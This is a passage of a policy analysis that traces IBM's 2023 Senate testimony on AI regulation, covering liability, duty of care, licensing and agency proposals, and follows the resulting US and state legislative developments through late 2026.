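Altman asked, "Can't people sue us?" He thought other laws already allowed lawsuits but agreed that clearer ones would be good. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits as one tool among several. He said they could take a decade or more, and that existing law had no good way to deal with mass-produced misinformation. Hawley asked whether he thought courts were slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways they were. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

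He offered Montgomery the last word. She had barely started when Blumenthal said she had suggested a duty of care, which he thought "fits the idea of a private right of action". She replied, "Yes, that's exactly right."

The duty of care came from her exchange with Graham, when she had said that IBM wanted to "condition liability on a reasonable care standard". IBM had proposed this in 2019 for social media, not AI. Online platforms would keep their immunity under Section 230 only if they took reasonable steps against unlawful uses of their services, such as quickly removing posts that promote suicide. The duty would apply to companies that host material, make it public and can moderate it. BloombergQuint's *IBM Proposes Curbing Legal Protections for Internet Companies* pointed out that this would mostly affect social media platforms and mean fewer changes for companies like IBM. It also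 predicted a wave of lawsuits while courts worked out what "reasonable care" meant.

The 2019 standard would remove a defence but would not create a right to sue. In Graham's example, a mother complained to a company three times about bullying and got no answer. Under IBM's proposal, she could argue that the company had lost its immunity by ignoring her, but she would still need a legal claim, such as negligence.

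None of the witnesses wanted Section 230 to protect AI, so there would be no immunity to remove. A reasonable-care standard would then work much like ordinary negligence, in which a company is liable if someone is hurt because it didn't take sensible precautions. This would suit precision regulation quite well, because a bank would be expected to take more precautions than a restaurant guide.

A duty of care also doesn't have to create a broad right to sue. The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* proposes a duty of care for platforms, overseen by a regulatory agency, with a safe harbour to limit lawsuits. Montgomery could have drawn this distinction for Blumenthal, but she agreed with him and made a different point, that "AI is not a shield". She said that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring because it relied too much on an AI tool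 is responsible today, just as if a person had made the decision.

This answers part of Hawley's concern. Federal law already lets individuals sue over discrimination in lending and employment, but it mainly helps them against the bank or the employer. It gives much less guidance on when the developer of a faulty model should pay.

### The written answers of June

On 5 June Montgomery sent the committee a list of what IBM supported, including enforcement by agencies with technical expertise "rather than through a private right of action" and federal preemption, meaning that a national law would override state laws on similar matters. Durbin had also asked whether AI needed a new liability framework. She said it did not, apart from possible "discrete situations" involving new kinds of harm, because existing common law (rules built up through judges' decisions) could mostly resolve liability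 questions.

The other two witnesses disagreed. Altman wanted a framework that would divide responsibility among AI companies, businesses building on their models, and users, based on the choices each controlled. Responsibility might depend on whether a developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether a user had deliberately bypassed them. Marcus wanted companies to be held responsible even for harm they caused indirectly, for example when criminals used their tools to run large numbers of bots.

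Montgomery's June answer looks like a reversal of what she said at the May hearing. Hawley had proposed a new federal right to sue, and when Blumenthal said her duty of care fitted that proposal, Montgomery called that exactly right. Less than three weeks later, she asked Congress not to include a right to sue.

Her position is consistent if she meant that people could go on suing under the common law and existing discrimination statutes, but that the new AI duties would not come with a new right to sue. An applicant whom the bank rejected because of race could sue, but only a regulator could act if the bank merely failed to carry out its impact assessment. Many American laws work this way, and IBM had long wanted the same for privacy. In a letter on privacy legislation, IBM (2022) warned that private suits would split national standards across hundreds of jurisdictions. It also opposed even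 a restricted right to sue, writing, "Limits won't work."

This defends the policy better than it defends Montgomery's answer to Blumenthal, who was plainly talking about Hawley's new right. Given IBM's letter from the previous year, her "exactly right" was probably a slip or a courtesy, and the June answer was the company's real position.

Others who had studied privacy enforcement were less confident in agencies. *Enforcement of Privacy Laws*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that there has been little enforcement or compliance where only state attorneys general can enforce such laws. It cites the American Civil Liberties Union's successful private suit against Clearview AI, which ended with the company agreeing not to sell its facial recognition system to private companies in the United States. The R Street Institute's *Limiting a Private Right of Action in Federal Data Security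 and Privacy* recommends a compromise that IBM had ruled out in its letter, in which a limited right to sue would serve as a backstop in case a change of government weakened enforcement.

The choice is more serious because a broadly worded federal act could preempt some of the lawsuits that Montgomery was relying on to settle liability, since most of the common law on injuries and negligence is state law. Congress could expressly preserve those suits, but she did not ask it to. Even if they survived, the agencies would have to enforce the new duties, and she had already agreed with Coons that they lacked the resources and many of the powers to do so.

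## How was the testimony received, and what became of its proposals?

Bloomberg News' *OpenAI, IBM urge U.S. senate to act on AI regulation* (2023) did not report that Montgomery opposed a new agency. It said both companies wanted senators to regulate AI more heavily, and it included her main idea of regulating uses of AI. On the agency, it contrasted Altman's welcome with Marcus's warning that industry might capture it. A reader could easily have thought Marcus was sceptical of creating an agency, although he had asked for a Cabinet-level organisation.

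The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described Montgomery's four elements in more detail, alongside Altman's licensing plan, but it also left out her answer about the agency. It disclosed that she sat on one of its advisory boards. The law firm Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023) obscured the disagreement further. Its executive summary said the "witnesses" advocated "licensing and transparency requirements", implying that all three had asked for licences. The Washington Examiner's *IBM executive to ask Congress for 'precision regulation' of artificial intelligence* could not have reported the dispute because it previewed the hearing from her prepared remarks, which did not mention an agency.

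The trade newspaper American Banker reported her answer to Graham, how she "tempered" it for Booker, and Hirono's objection. The issue mattered to its readers because banks use AI to decide who gets credit, and the choice between a new agency and existing ones would affect their compliance costs.

IBM and OpenAI both asked for regulation, so it was reasonable to pair them. But the licences Altman proposed would apply to OpenAI and a few rivals, while most of the duties Montgomery proposed would apply to companies deploying AI.

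### Few people wrote about Montgomery

Montgomery's testimony seems to have drawn little published comment of its own. Critics focused on Altman, the more famous witness. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, said his suggestions did not go far enough and should include limits on biometric data and on AI in policing. She also saw an "irony" in hearing about the dangers of AI from people who were rapidly releasing it.

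The first criticism is compatible with precision regulation, because a limit on police use of AI regulates a specific use of the technology. The second does not easily apply to IBM, which had not released a chatbot to the general public.

Hodan Omaar's argument against a single AI regulator supported Montgomery's side, but it was a general one. Marcus disagreed with Montgomery in substance without criticising her. Near the end of the hearing, he told Blumenthal that "some enforcement arm" should be able to examine AI models and their data and run its own tests. Such powers go well beyond the fact sheets Montgomery wanted developers to publish, because the reliability of a fact sheet depends on the company that fills it in.

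Senators gave the most direct verdicts. Hirono thought Congress would need to do "a heck of a lot more" than look at what people use AI for. Blumenthal was kinder, though his praise was modest. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that Congress needed more than the concepts of licensing and a new agency, and credited Montgomery with alluding to the hard decisions about "how to frame the rules to fit the risk". He added that the rules also had to be enforceable.

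### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Less than four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing AI developers. They announced their framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, calls for an independent oversight body to run the licensing. To get a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models, test them before deployment, manage their risks and report serious incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, which addressed the worry about regulatory capture.

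The senators' licensing proposal covered more than Altman had asked for, because they cited GPT-4, which was already on the market, as an example of a model that would need a licence. They also included models "used in high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. If lending counted as such a situation, even a modest model that only scored loan applications could need a licence. The senators had adopted Montgomery's focus on risky uses but applied it through licensing, the tool she least wanted.

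Other parts were closer to her proposal. Developers would disclose essential information about training data, accuracy, limitations and safety to users and deployers. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI. Companies using AI in high-risk situations would have to tell people when it was helping to make decisions about them, particularly adverse ones, and people could ask for a human review. Notice and review would help the rejected loan applicant, whom Montgomery's original rule about interacting with AI might not have covered.

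The framework gave Hawley what he had wanted on lawsuits in May. It includes private rights of action, which Montgomery had opposed in her June answers, and a clarification that Section 230 does not apply to AI. It also suggests letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the new body.

Blumenthal presented the framework at another hearing on 12 September, describing it as "risk-based rules". He also disagreed with colleagues who thought existing laws were enough, saying that laws on airline and drug safety do not remove the need for specific rules on cars and medical devices. Montgomery wanted new duties as well, so she did not quite hold the view he was criticising, but his argument does count against relying on existing regulators to enforce those duties.

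Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same hearing that Congress should require licences for both advanced models and high-risk uses, and set up an independent agency. NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, took a position closer to IBM's, though he was willing to accept some licensing. He pointed out that existing laws already covered many uses of AI, and thought high-risk sectors could have stricter licensing than other uses.

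Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. Congress did not pass one, but the framework's ideas later reappeared in separate bills. In September 2025, he and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for testing before deployment, to check whether people could turn them into weapons or lose control of them (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). The programme would be part of the Department of Energy, whose secretary would also develop a permanent evaluation framework (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

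Montgomery might have liked the bill's choice of an existing department, but that department would test the technology itself, before anyone had put it to a particular use.

Hawley and Durbin addressed lawsuits in another bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring liability claims when a system harmed them. Hawley's office compares this to parents suing the maker of a defective toy car.

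### IBM against licences

At the May hearing, Montgomery told Graham that some AI tools might "potentially" need a licence. By that autumn, IBM opposed licensing. Its chief executive, Krishna, set out three principles in a signed essay: regulate the risk of AI and not its algorithms, make those who create and deploy it accountable, and support open innovation instead of a licensing regime. He argued that licences would raise costs, hurt small companies and open-source developers, and "cement the market power of a few players".

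This is a serious objection, and Marcus had raised a version of it at the hearing. IBM also had its own reasons to care, because a licence for AI creators might have applied to its customers as well as to IBM. In the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors*, an interview from the same autumn, Montgomery said that IBM was focused on "enabling our clients to be AI creators".

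Krishna's essay also replaced the wrench with a better analogy, computer chips, which are powerful and general-purpose, as AI models are. He wrote that the government has never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulates when, where and how people use them. He was right about invention, but the government does regulate some chips by their capability. In 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China, based largely on how much computing they could do.

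IBM's CEO went further than Montgomery on liability. In an October 2023 interview with Politico, *IBM CEO*, he said "two thousand years of economic history" showed that people become more accountable when they are legally liable for what they create. He said developers should be liable for flaws that lead to real harm, and deployers for misusing the technology. He admitted that IBM would face some legal risk, but thought it would be limited because IBM mostly built models for other companies. IBM had also just promised to protect business customers against copyright claims over its generative AI.

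Krishna did not explain how the law should enforce this accountability, the question Montgomery had struggled to answer. His principle seems to fit the AI LEAD Act fairly well, but IBM's opposition to a private right of action is hard to reconcile with the bill.

In late 2023, IBM backed the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, whose sponsors included Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would have sorted AI systems by their potential impact and required risk assessments for the most critical ones. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, praised its "balanced approach" in a statement released by Thune's office. The bill did not become law, but both senators became important again in 2026.

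Montgomery described the hearing in a 2024 AI Academy video, *Congressional Testimony on AI Ethics*. She said she had not expected so much attention. After three years of building accountability for AI at IBM, she had taken that work for granted, and the questions made her realise that "not everyone is ready for this". She recalled the main disagreement as whether to regulate uses of AI or license the technology. She did not mention the proposed agency, or that she had partly agreed with licensing.

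She also made a practical argument that she had not made to the senators. She said that by the time a rule about technology is written, engineers will have found other ways to get the same result. This is a good reason not to write a particular technique into law, but a weaker argument against the thresholds Altman preferred, because a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen does not depend on how engineers built the model.

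The video connects the campaign against licences with open models, which others can download, inspect and adapt. IBM and Meta, which published open models, had co-founded the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions. Montgomery argued that AI would be safer if universities, regulators and independent experts could all test it for flaws. That would help to find problems such as bias, but would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, since a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

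IBM kept to this message into 2025. Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President* reported that Montgomery used her credit and restaurant examples again in Seoul in May 2024. The following April, the Daily Tribune (2025), a Philippine newspaper, carried the same three principles, including the opposition to licensing.

In later interviews, Krishna put less weight on new duties. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), published five months after Montgomery had left for General Motors, he said IBM still wanted federal legislation. When asked which rules the government should impose, he named none and instead listed existing protections, such as mail fraud and consumer finance laws, which he said could apply to anyone who tried to "purposefully misuse AI".

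That answer leaves out much of Montgomery's testimony. A bank may not be deliberately misusing a model that turns down too many applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The impact assessments she proposed were meant to find such problems before they hurt people, whereas a fraud prosecution comes afterwards and requires intent.

By May 2026, Krishna had also become more relaxed about government checks on models. The US government was examining models from companies including Google and Microsoft for national security risks. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he praised bank regulators for regulating the "use case" of AI, but said the security reviews would serve "everybody very well" if they took days or weeks and did not become a "bloated bureaucracy". This was a concession because a security review examines the model itself rather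 than its use, although he did not endorse requiring developers to get a licence.

### The law in late 2026

By then Altman, who had been the best-known supporter of licences, was far less enthusiastic about an agency than he had been in 2023. In May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior government approval would be disastrous, though he did not rule out a lighter licence.

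As of December 2026, Congress has not created an AI agency, a licence for AI models or a general set of rules for high-risk uses. But members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

States have passed their own laws. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI closely resembled Montgomery's proposal. It covered important decisions in areas such as lending and employment, imposed duties on developers and deployers, and required impact assessments. It also left enforcement to the attorney general and created no private right of action. But Colorado postponed the law before it took effect. California took the opposite approach in 2025, with a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

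IBM wanted a national law to override such state laws. In 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tried to get a moratorium on state AI regulation through Congress, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Krishna told Axios he was "sorry" that it "got stomped on". The moratorium would have held back state rules before Congress had agreed on national ones, whereas Montgomery had asked for limits on state rules and national regulation together.

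A House draft from June 2026 comes closer to that bargain. In it, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Altman's biological example had exposed much the same weakness in Montgomery's plan.

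Thune, now the Senate majority leader, has been working with Klobuchar and Cruz on a tougher bill. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) described these terms in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

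| | IBM's position in 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the strictest duties apply to | High-risk uses | Advanced general-purpose models and models in high-risk uses | The most advanced models |
| Government control over release | None; IBM opposed licences by the autumn | Licences from an independent body | Power to block unsafe models |
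| State AI laws | Federal law overrides them | State attorneys general may share enforcement | Federal law overrides them |

Blocking a release differs from refusing a licence because the government would have to step in. But the difference would be small if every advanced model had to pass a government test before release.

The draft would give IBM the national override it wanted, but without the use-based rules that were supposed to come with it. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered. A bank using an ordinary model to assess loans would have no new duties. If the override covered laws like Colorado's, the bank's loan applicants could end up with less protection than before.

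The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is even further from precision regulation, because it would outlaw superintelligent AI regardless of its intended use. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to remain, but they think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.
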